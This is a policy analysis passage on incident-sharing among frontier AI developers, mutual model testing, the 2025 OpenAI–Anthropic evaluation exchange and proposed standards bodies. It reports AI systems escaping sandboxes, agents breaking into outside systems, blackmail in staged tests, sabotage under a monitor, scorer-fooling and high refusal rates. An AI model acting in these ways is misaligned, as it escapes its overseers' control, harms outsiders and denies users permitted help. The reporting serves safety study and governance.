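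The signatories did not define "serious" or "material", set a deadline for an alert or name anyone to receive it. The definitions matter because OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents this autumn, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, which relays a report by Axios. Many came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one set of these tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but the task was impossible without escaping. Recipients will soon ignore all alerts if every such attempt triggers one, but alerts will arrive too late if they are sent only after proven damage. A workable scheme might require an immediate alert when a model reaches an outsider's system, a weekly report when it escapes a sandbox by a new method, and only a running count of failed attempts.

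The list of signatories published by the Government of the Netherlands matches the Forum's membership poorly. The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Half of the Forum's members signed, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Hugging Face signed but does not belong to the Forum. Neither group therefore includes everyone who needed a warning in the summer of 2026.

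### The cryptography disclosure

Within a month of the Paris meeting, the public learned that competing developers had shared a grave warning early, but with the American government rather than through a forum of their own. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, so no single software company could repair them. The remedy was to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

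*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which relies mostly on unnamed sources, reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests models, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

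The public part took less than a week:

- 30 November: Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, found by unreleased models. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical.
- 2 December: The NSA called for an immediate move to stronger encryption and cited the companies' private disclosures. Eight technology companies backed the call. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA and two other agencies assured the public that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
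- 5 December: OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement about their findings, and the White House circulated it.

This sequence confused people. Reuters' *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) led with the NSA's alarming phrase, while the other notice was reassuring. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quoted a security researcher, Steve Povolny, who thought the two notices were about different questions. Ordinary encrypted traffic was safe for the moment, but spies can store it now and read it once they have a method. Many readers could also have assumed that the NSA meant Anthropic's paper from two days earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's notice concerned a different discovery, but declined to name the companies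 responsible. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements of 5 December as an effort to avoid a repeat of the chaos.

Each company reported to the government, and officials could compare the reports, which gave them knowledge neither company had from its own work. If two laboratories independently find similar weaknesses, a third, perhaps in China, may well find them too, so the case for moving quickly is stronger than it would be with either report alone. The government then consulted the companies on what to disclose and when, but kept considerable control over the timing. VandeHei reports that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

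The hub also made requests. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report relayed by AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* cites a Financial Times account of a narrower request, under which the companies would continue only through small teams working closely with the agency. The companies appear to have continued testing, and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. If they did continue, they kept control of their decisions even under pressure from an intelligence agency. But VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is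 right, the government has gone well beyond consultation in other cases, and the public does not know the rules.

Outsiders could check very little of this. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but that they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how long either company took to report, and independent cryptographers cannot test the claim that the public faces no immediate threat. The best corroboration came from Ollie Whitehouse of the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, who told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid. He is technically qualified and works for neither company, but he too was asking the public to trust an assessment it could not see. The companies were justified in keeping their methods secret, since a full description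 might have helped an attacker. They had less reason to withhold the dates, because they could have given at least the number of days between discovery and report without describing any mathematics.

### Where the light designs work best

A warning can reach its recipients within hours once the participants have agreed who receives warnings and how to label them. The Forum's members took 20 months to agree on this, and the cryptography talks, which began in summer, lasted more than two months before the public warning. The delay before that warning may have been wise, because the agencies needed time to prepare advice. Speed matters more when a model is loose on a network, and a centre should then send a short, uncertain alert first and explain later. According to Asianet Newsable, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had instead disclosed incidents more slowly than it would have liked, because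 it was also trying to understand huge volumes of logs and work with the organisations affected.

Trust came fairly easily in the cryptography case because the companies had found a flaw in widely used mathematics, and reporting it made them look responsible. A developer whose agent has entered a government health portal has much more to lose by reporting it. Voluntary sharing therefore works best for attacks by outsiders and weaknesses that nobody caused, and worst for a developer's own failures. Having a neutral party hold the information and limiting how it can be used can make developers more willing to share their own failures, but probably not as willing as they are to share other problems unless they have some duty to report.

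Each developer still controls its own models, so it is clear who decides. It is harder to tell whether anyone acted on a warning. NASA's public database partly helps with this, because researchers can study its reports without knowing who wrote them. A centre for frontier developers could publish the number of warnings it received, the median time between discovery and alert, and the share of recipients that replied. Members would still keep their secrets, but because there are so few of them, the centre might have to publish its figures yearly to avoid identifying a company.

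In the July incident, these designs would probably have shortened the search for the culprit without preventing the attack. Under a duty to consult, OpenAI would have had to explain to other developers why it was safe to resume its tests on 7 July, and one of them might have asked whether the agents could still reach the internet. But OpenAI's staff had the evidence and chose to resume, and the other developers would have relied on their account. The designs would more likely have helped after the break-in, when a centre that accepted reports from victims as well as developers could have combined Hugging Face's and OpenAI's evidence before 20 July.

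## Can competing developers test one another's models?

A developer can warn others only about problems it has noticed. OpenAI took weeks to notice that its agent had entered the Australian health portal, and could not warn anyone until then. Mutual testing gives another developer's staff, with different tools, a chance to find problems the owner has missed.

### The exchange of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

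All six models were already on the market. The testers used each company's public API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safety filters outside the models, because when a filter blocks a dangerous question, testers can't see how the model would have answered it. The results therefore describe the models alone. ChatGPT can add its own instructions and filters, so its users might have seen safer behaviour.

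| Tester | Area | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Obeying the operator's instructions over a user's | Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at guarding a password, and slightly beat it when instructions conflicted |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini, though grading errors explained most of the gap in one test |
| OpenAI | Invented facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
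| OpenAI | Scheming, such as lying about a task or sabotaging it | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates across 13 scenarios, each run 100 times |
| Anthropic | Helping with misuse | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with harmful requests, including requests for advice on terrorist attacks |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
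| Anthropic | Blackmail in a staged scenario | o3 resorted to it in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1% |
| Anthropic | Sabotage under the eye of a monitor | The Claude models succeeded more often, largely because Anthropic's tools suited them better |

Overall, Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models. Neither company claimed that its numbers ranked the models fairly. Anthropic's tools were built for Claude and made OpenAI's models call software in an unfamiliar format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with that format in about 6% of transcripts. The tools could not run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model.

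OpenAI's tests were skewed in a different way. Its staff had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by testing them on OpenAI's smaller models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Its automated grader also marked some safe answers as failures, more often for Claude. In one case a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants, and Opus 4 replied with lawful selection criteria, which the grader counted as a successful jailbreak. OpenAI's staff caught such errors by reading the transcripts, which takes time.

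The exercise mostly confirmed known weaknesses rather than revealing new ones. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. OpenAI found the unusual scenarios most valuable, such as tests of whether a model would report its own operator to the press. Bowman and colleagues said that they learned about limitations in Claude from OpenAI's results, and learned how to improve their own tests by testing OpenAI's models. These are respectable results for a pilot on models that millions of people had already used, but they do not show whether a competitor would find a grave flaw in a new model.

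### What happened to the access

In early August 2025, before the two reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic told Wired at the time that it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

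The joint publication went ahead despite the quarrel, which is mildly encouraging. But this was an easy test, because Anthropic had finished its own evaluations weeks earlier and OpenAI had probably finished most of its work too. A dispute halfway through the evaluation of an unreleased model would strain the arrangement much more. Developers could prepare by putting safety access in a separate contract, with its own accounts and a notice period, so that a sales department could not end it abruptly.

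By early December 2026 neither company had announced a second exchange, and no other developers were publicly known to have held one. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that the members of the Frontier Model Forum did not share unreleased models with one another. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had expected closely coordinated exchanges to stay a small part of the company's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

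One-sided testing has continued. Researchers led by fellows at Anthropic, with colleagues from the developer Thinking Machines Lab, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between competing principles. Researchers can do such work on any model they can buy access to. But they need the owner's help to relax the filters, see a model before release or examine its internals, so a formal arrangement matters most for those kinds of access.

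### Musk's proposal

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wants competitors to test one another's models before release. In an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026, he suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks and give one another a week or two of early access to each new model. The government would step in only if a company failed to address a serious concern. Musk thinks competitors are better placed than officials to spot technical risks, according to CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*.

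Musk returned to the idea on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, relaying CNBC, reported that he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies as participants. Each company would run its own safety tests on all the others' models. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026), competitors would get early access through an API and publicly warn of any flaw the owner had not fixed. An owner that ignored a warning would risk civil or criminal claims. Musk conceded that the method was imperfect but believed it would make finding problems dramatically more likely.

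Musk's competitors had not agreed to his scheme when he spoke, and their leaders preferred testers who were not competitors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just proposed embedded evaluators, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test models before deployment (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). Musk had posted that "Dario is right", but he later clarified that he shared Amodei's view of the danger without accepting his whole plan (澎湃新闻, *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾*, 2026). The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett called the private sector the right place to deal with concerns about AI, which leaves room for Musk's scheme but does not endorse it.

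Musk is an awkward advocate for this idea. He has testified under oath that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models to train its own model, Grok, according to Awesome Agents Weekly's *Musk Admits Grok Used OpenAI Models*. OpenAI would be taking a serious risk if it gave xAI an unreleased model without strict conditions. But other developers could start testing one another's models without him.

Including the Chinese companies is harder. Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față* reported that Musk thinks China would probably agree. He would also need Washington to accept Chinese engineers probing unreleased American models. Testing could start with released models. Several Chinese developers already publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so American competitors can test those models thoroughly without asking.

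A review just before release would also come too late to catch dangers that arise during internal testing, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. To cover those dangers, a developer would have to give competitors access before starting its own riskiest tests, when it would least want anyone to see the model.

### How much access a tester needs

| Access | What the tester can learn | What the owner risks |
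|---|---|---|
| Public product, filters on | How the model treats an ordinary customer | Very little |
| Public API, some filters relaxed | How the model itself responds to dangerous requests | A leak of harmful answers |
| Unreleased model through a private API | Which dangers remain while there is time to fix them | Early news of its launch and the model's abilities |
| The model's private reasoning text | Whether an innocent answer followed a bad plan | Material that could help a competitor train its own model |
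| Permission to retrain a copy | What an attacker could do after training away the refusals | Clues about how it trained the model |
| Weights and internal activity | Signs of knowledge or aims that the answers conceal | Theft of the whole model |

The 2025 exchange was at the second level, but access was unequal: OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning in its report, while Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Reasoning text doesn't always reveal deception, either. o3's reasoning was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often deceived without using words that would give it away. Musk's proposal is at the third level. The deeper levels would probably require the tester's staff to work on the owner's premises, so that the weights never leave the building.

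Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because an owner that knows them in advance can train the model to pass without making it safer. Secrecy is difficult when the model runs on the owner's servers, where the owner can record every question. A contract can forbid the owner from keeping the questions or training on them. A neutral host that ran the model and the tests on machines neither company controls would offer stronger protection, but the owner would have to trust the host with the model's weights.

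The opposite danger is that the tester copies the model. Limiting the number of questions makes copying harder, but a proper test needs many. Anthropic, for example, based its misuse scores on about 1,250 long conversations. The owner should also insist on named testers who do not build models, a ban on training with the answers, and deletion of the answers after the test.

Take the hypothetical developers from earlier, and suppose that Birch tests Alder's next model:

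1. Birch deposits its test plan with a neutral party, so that it cannot later drop a test because the result was inconvenient.
2. Alder opens a private API to Birch's named testers and relaxes the filters that would interfere.
3. Birch reports anything urgent to Alder the same day and sends its full draft at the end.
4. Alder has five working days to correct errors and write a reply. It may ask Birch to leave out trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, and the neutral party settles any disagreement.
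5. Birch publishes its findings with Alder's reply attached. Alder cannot veto publication.
6. Alder decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic used a simple version of the right of reply in 2025, when they exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. Under Musk's version, competitors would raise a public alarm if a flaw went unrepaired. That would give the model's owner a reason to fix the flaw quickly, but it could also alert attackers to it, so the alarm should describe the danger without revealing how to exploit it.

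### Why testers disagree

Even government testers, who have no product to sell, can get different results from the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government testing bodies, held its first joint exercise in 2024. American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. Small differences in method affected the scores, as did technical changes that make a model cheaper to run. Two testers may think they are testing the same model when their hosting companies have set it up differently.

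In the network's second exercise, a larger group of institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages with over 6,000 translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automated grader, judged against human reviewers. A tester working only in English could therefore, in good faith, overstate how safe a model is for users in Kenya or Malaysia.

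A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led those on cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to run such tests properly and did not try to rank the models. That was sensible, because an agent uses software over many steps, and a fault in the test equipment can look like a fault in the agent. Anthropic's 6% error rate came from a problem of this kind.

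Developers should not assume malice when a competitor gives their model a bad score. Before the real tests, Alder and Birch could both run the same small public test on the same model and compare scores. If the scores differ, there is a problem with their testing equipment, and it is better to find it before a bad score causes a dispute.

### What a second and third set of tests adds

As a hypothetical example, suppose one suite of tests catches 40% of a model's serious flaws and misses 60%. If three suites are equally good and their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a flaw is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so together they catch about 78%.

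Now suppose half of all serious flaws are of a kind that no suite covers. Each suite still catches 40% of all serious flaws, which is 80% of the half that the suites cover. Together, three suites catch 99.2% of the covered half, or just under 50% of all serious flaws.

| Number of suites | Caught if misses are independent | Caught if no suite covers half the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
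| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 49.6% |

In the second case, a fourth suite of the same type would add only 0.3 percentage points. A fourth suite that caught 40% of the neglected flaws and nothing else would add 20 points, although it would look poor by itself because it would find only half as many flaws as any of the others.

Developers' suites are probably closer to the second case than the first. OpenAI observed that many of Anthropic's evaluations were closely aligned with its own research agenda, and the companies read the same papers and hire some of the same contractors. Still, the exchange gave some evidence that variety helps, because Anthropic's two automated auditors produced different results and either result alone would have been misleading. In tests with the first auditor, which worked from prepared scenarios, o3 generally resisted misuse better than Claude Opus 4. In tests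 with the second, which chose its own approach in many short conversations, o3 showed no advantage over the Claude 4 models.

A mutual testing scheme should therefore coordinate who tests what. If five developers all run their favourite jailbreaks on a new model, the owner gets five similar reports. It would be better for one developer to test the model in a rare language, another to give it ordinary office work of the kind that led an OpenAI agent into the Medicare portal, and another to check whether it tries to fool the scorer. The owner should also bring in testers from outside the industry, who may think of dangers that no developer has considered.

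### Would competitors judge one another fairly?

Two developers that test each other's models every few months have a reason to go easy on each other. Birch knows that Alder will soon test Birch's model, and a mild report on Alder's model may bring a mild one in return. They can do this without conspiring, because each can choose easy tests or describe a bad result in mild language.

They also have reasons to be harsh. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing a share sale of up to $100 billion, and a badly timed public warning from a competitor could have cost it a great deal of money. Investors do react to talk of danger. La Tercera reported that shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10% on the Monday after Amodei called for slower development. Musk told the summit that Anthropic cared more about safety than OpenAI did. He may be right, but OpenAI would probably not want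 him to evaluate its next model.

The 2025 reports show little sign of sabotage. OpenAI published results in which Claude beat OpenAI's models, and explained where its grader had treated Claude unfairly. Anthropic found serious problems in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but praised o3. Excessive politeness is harder to rule out, because each company chose which tests to run and outsiders cannot see what it left out. Both companies could also be generous because much less was at stake than in a release decision.

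Developers could reduce both temptations by assigning testers at random. For example, Birch might test Alder while Cedar tests Birch. Two testers per model would be better still, because a lenient report would stand out beside a strict one. The neutral party could also repeat a sample of the tests and occasionally send testers a model with a planted flaw to see whether they report it.

How quickly developers can test one another's models depends largely on preparation. Anthropic finished testing in early July 2025 and published about seven weeks later, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5. That would be too slow for Musk's window of a week or two. If contracts, accounts and equipment were ready, developers could probably run their automated tests within days, although reading transcripts and investigating odd results would take longer. Mutual testing is poorly suited to the first hours of an emergency,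 but it could help soon afterwards. For example, if one company finds that its agents are fooling a scorer, the others can check whether theirs do the same.

Trust is the main obstacle. To have a model tested before release, a developer must show a competitor a product it has not announced, and competition law limits what the two may tell each other. Starting with released models and relaxed filters, as in 2025, is much easier. Two or three successful rounds might persuade a developer to let a competitor run a narrow test on an unreleased model, such as a test for biological weapons risks.

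The owner remains responsible for the release, but it may present a clean report as permission. Birch should therefore publish what it did not test as prominently as what it did. The contract must also specify who is responsible for an accident during testing. In a hacking test, the model may run on the owner's servers while its tools run in the competitor's sandbox. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about a similar arrangement, and Claude reached the real internet. Before each test, one named person should be responsible for checking that the sandbox is sealed, and people at both companies should be able to stop the run.

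## What could a common testing and standards body do?

Mutual testing becomes unwieldy as more developers join. Six developers that all test one another need 15 contracts and run 30 sets of tests in each round. With a common testing body, they need six contracts and six sets of tests, and nobody has to show an unreleased model to a competitor. The body can keep permanent staff and hold every developer to the same standard. But the developers then depend on one organisation's judgement, so it matters a great deal who controls that organisation and what it may do with a bad result.

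### Hassabis's proposal

The best-known plan dates from 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. (He stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States establish a standards body, which would work like this:

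1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and sets thresholds on them. Any model that reaches the thresholds counts as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
2. The developer voluntarily submits the model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
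4. If a critical weakness appears after release, the developer and the body work on it together.
5. Once the assessments have proved effective, passing them becomes a condition of deployment in the American market.

The developer keeps its decision authority until the last step. The second step is loose, because a developer could submit its model two days before launch and still meet the requirement of "up to" 30 days before. Some coverage, including *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a better rule.

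Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, since good staff and large-scale testing are expensive. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would create its own, keep them secret and update them perhaps every quarter. Hassabis also told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

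He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. This is a far greater power than testing, and he did not explain who would decide to use it or what would happen to a developer that refused.

Hassabis's scheme, like Musk's peer review, would come too late for dangers that arise during internal testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Dario Amodei's 30 November proposals come closer to covering such cases. They include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

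Kahn reports that Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

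### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a common testing and standards body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that officials drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

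On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body would have no government oversight and was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Nearly everything known about its design comes from that report's unnamed sources, as relayed by 李 and others.

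The planned authority would have four main jobs:

- Supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release.
- Writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Turning the developers' existing voluntary pledges into practical standards.
- Accrediting auditors, so that a developer could not hire an unqualified friend and call the result an independent audit.

The incident rules may be the most useful of these. In the summer of 2026 each developer decided for itself when to tell victims, contractors and the public, and an agreed deadline would have been a simple improvement. Accreditation may come too late for the first audits, because the companies that signed the White House Accord will probably choose their auditors before the authority can accredit anyone. They have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted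 in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, and wanted further tests in addition to CAISI's. Nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

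Membership was also undecided. The group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers that publish their models' weights, though later rounds could if their models reached the thresholds. This would leave out a company whose model had broken into another organisation's systems that summer. No funding arrangement is publicly known. Without the government, the developers would presumably provide most of the money.

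The candidates under discussion for the leading posts were well chosen to reassure both American parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. If she took the post and stayed at METR, she would advise a body that might accredit her own organisation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

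By early December 2026 the authority was still a plan. No reliable report confirmed a news aggregator's claim in October that it had launched, and the three companies are not known to have named a chief executive or published any rules. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much. In that person's experience, companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to answer public concern about a risk.

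### How FINRA enforces its rules

Hassabis and the three companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, as their model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by the SEC.

FINRA gets its power mainly from federal law. With few exceptions, a brokerage that deals with the public must join a securities association registered with the SEC, and FINRA is the only one. Most of its rules take effect only after the SEC has published them for comment and approved them. Its staff can demand records and testimony from members. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and in 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million. A firm that disagrees with a penalty can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the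 SEC, and finally to a federal court.

A voluntary AI body could copy FINRA's procedures without having its enforcement powers. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned authority's enforcement powers had not been set out, so the table's right-hand column describes what any voluntary body could have.

| Power | FINRA | A voluntary AI body |
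|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires it of nearly every brokerage | A developer can stay out or leave |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most of them | Members agree on them, with no public approval |
| Records | Staff can demand them and punish a refusal | Staff see what the contract allows |
| Fines | A firm that refuses to pay risks its business | Members could agree to fines by contract, but one that objects could leave |
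| Expulsion | It ends the firm's business as a broker | The developer loses its membership and can still release models |
| Appeals | An internal council, the SEC and the courts | Whatever members set up, plus ordinary contract law |

Even FINRA cannot freely use its greatest power, which is to expel a member. In 2022 one of its panels found that Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, had misused customers' money, and ordered its expulsion. Alpine appealed within FINRA and also sued, arguing that a private body was wielding government power unconstitutionally. In 2023 FINRA opened a fast-track case seeking Alpine's immediate expulsion, alleging tens of thousands of violations of an order to stop its misconduct.

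In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine through the fast-track case before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably win on this point, because expulsion would destroy the firm before any government official had looked at the case. They allowed FINRA to continue the fast-track case in the meantime. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

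The ruling rests on limits to the power that government may give private bodies, so it would hardly affect an authority that developers can join and leave freely. It would matter if Congress made the authority's approval a condition of release. A private body could then keep a model off the market by itself, which would resemble FINRA's expulsion of Alpine, and a court might require a public agency to review the decision before it took effect. Judges might be more lenient about a hold of a few days, which would do less damage than expulsion.

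### Publishing, certifying and blocking

Suppose a common testing body tests the next model from Alder, one of the hypothetical developers from earlier, and finds that it can guide a beginner through an attack on a water company's network. The body could have any of three powers over the model's release.

| Power | What Alder can still do | Where the pressure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the finding | Release the model the next day | Customers, journalists, investors and possibly the courts |
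| Withhold a certificate | Release the model without one | Anyone who refuses to buy or insure an uncertified model |
| Block the release | Repair the model or appeal | A law, or a contract that Alder signed earlier |

If the body only publishes its findings, Alder shares information and judgement but keeps every decision about its model. Alder will have to explain an unpopular choice, but it may have good reasons for making it. For example, the finding could be wrong, or Alder could have added a filter after the test.

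How much a certificate matters depends on who asks for it, and some become almost compulsory. American manufacturers have long submitted electrical goods to private laboratories such as UL, partly because shops and building inspectors look for the laboratory's mark. If hospitals, banks and government departments bought only certified models, Alder would keep its legal authority to decide on releases, but might lose too many sales if it released a model without a certificate. The people who set the certificate's conditions would then have much of the practical power over releases, even if they never blocked one.

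Blocking takes away some of Alder's control over the fourth step of decision authority, acting on one's own systems. The American government has already done this. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules, Axios reports. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". The episode is a good argument for written rules, though these could equally govern a public agency.

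Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it opens, while Hassabis would start with voluntary tests, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes Amodei's November essay: "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He is right that a voluntary body can't bind a developer that stays out. But a body with untried tests will make mistakes, and these do more harm when it can block releases.

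Suppose the body tests 20 models a year, of which two have a grave flaw. Its tests catch 80% of grave flaws and wrongly fail 10% of sound models. On average, it will fail 1.6 flawed models and 1.8 of the 18 sound ones each year, so slightly more than half of the models it fails will be sound. If the body only publishes its findings, a mistake leads to an argument and a retest, but if it blocks releases, a sound model stays off the market until somebody corrects the error.

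The body could give each failed model a second, different test and block only those that fail both. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent, the body will wrongly block only 0.18 sound models a year, and about 88% of its blocks will be right. But it will let through 0.72 flawed models a year instead of 0.4. The body could reduce this problem by starting with the power to publish and using the early years to measure its error rates. Hassabis's plan to wait until the tests have proved effective therefore makes sense, as long as someone other than the developers decides when they have.

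### Government testers under separate agreements

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already test models for several developers, though neither is a common body run by the developers themselves. Each makes a separate agreement with each company. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their launches. The agreements did not let the testers veto a release.

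In 2025, CAISI's testers found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick that takes over the agent's instructions could have gained control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the holes within one business day.

Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, which a private body would struggle to obtain. But politics can quickly weaken a government testing office. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, leaving the office without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Kahn writes that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that CAISI was thought to have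 lost influence to other departments.

The testing is also not always as voluntary as the agreements suggest. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and administers most American export controls. A developer may find it hard to refuse a test when another office in the same department could freeze its model.

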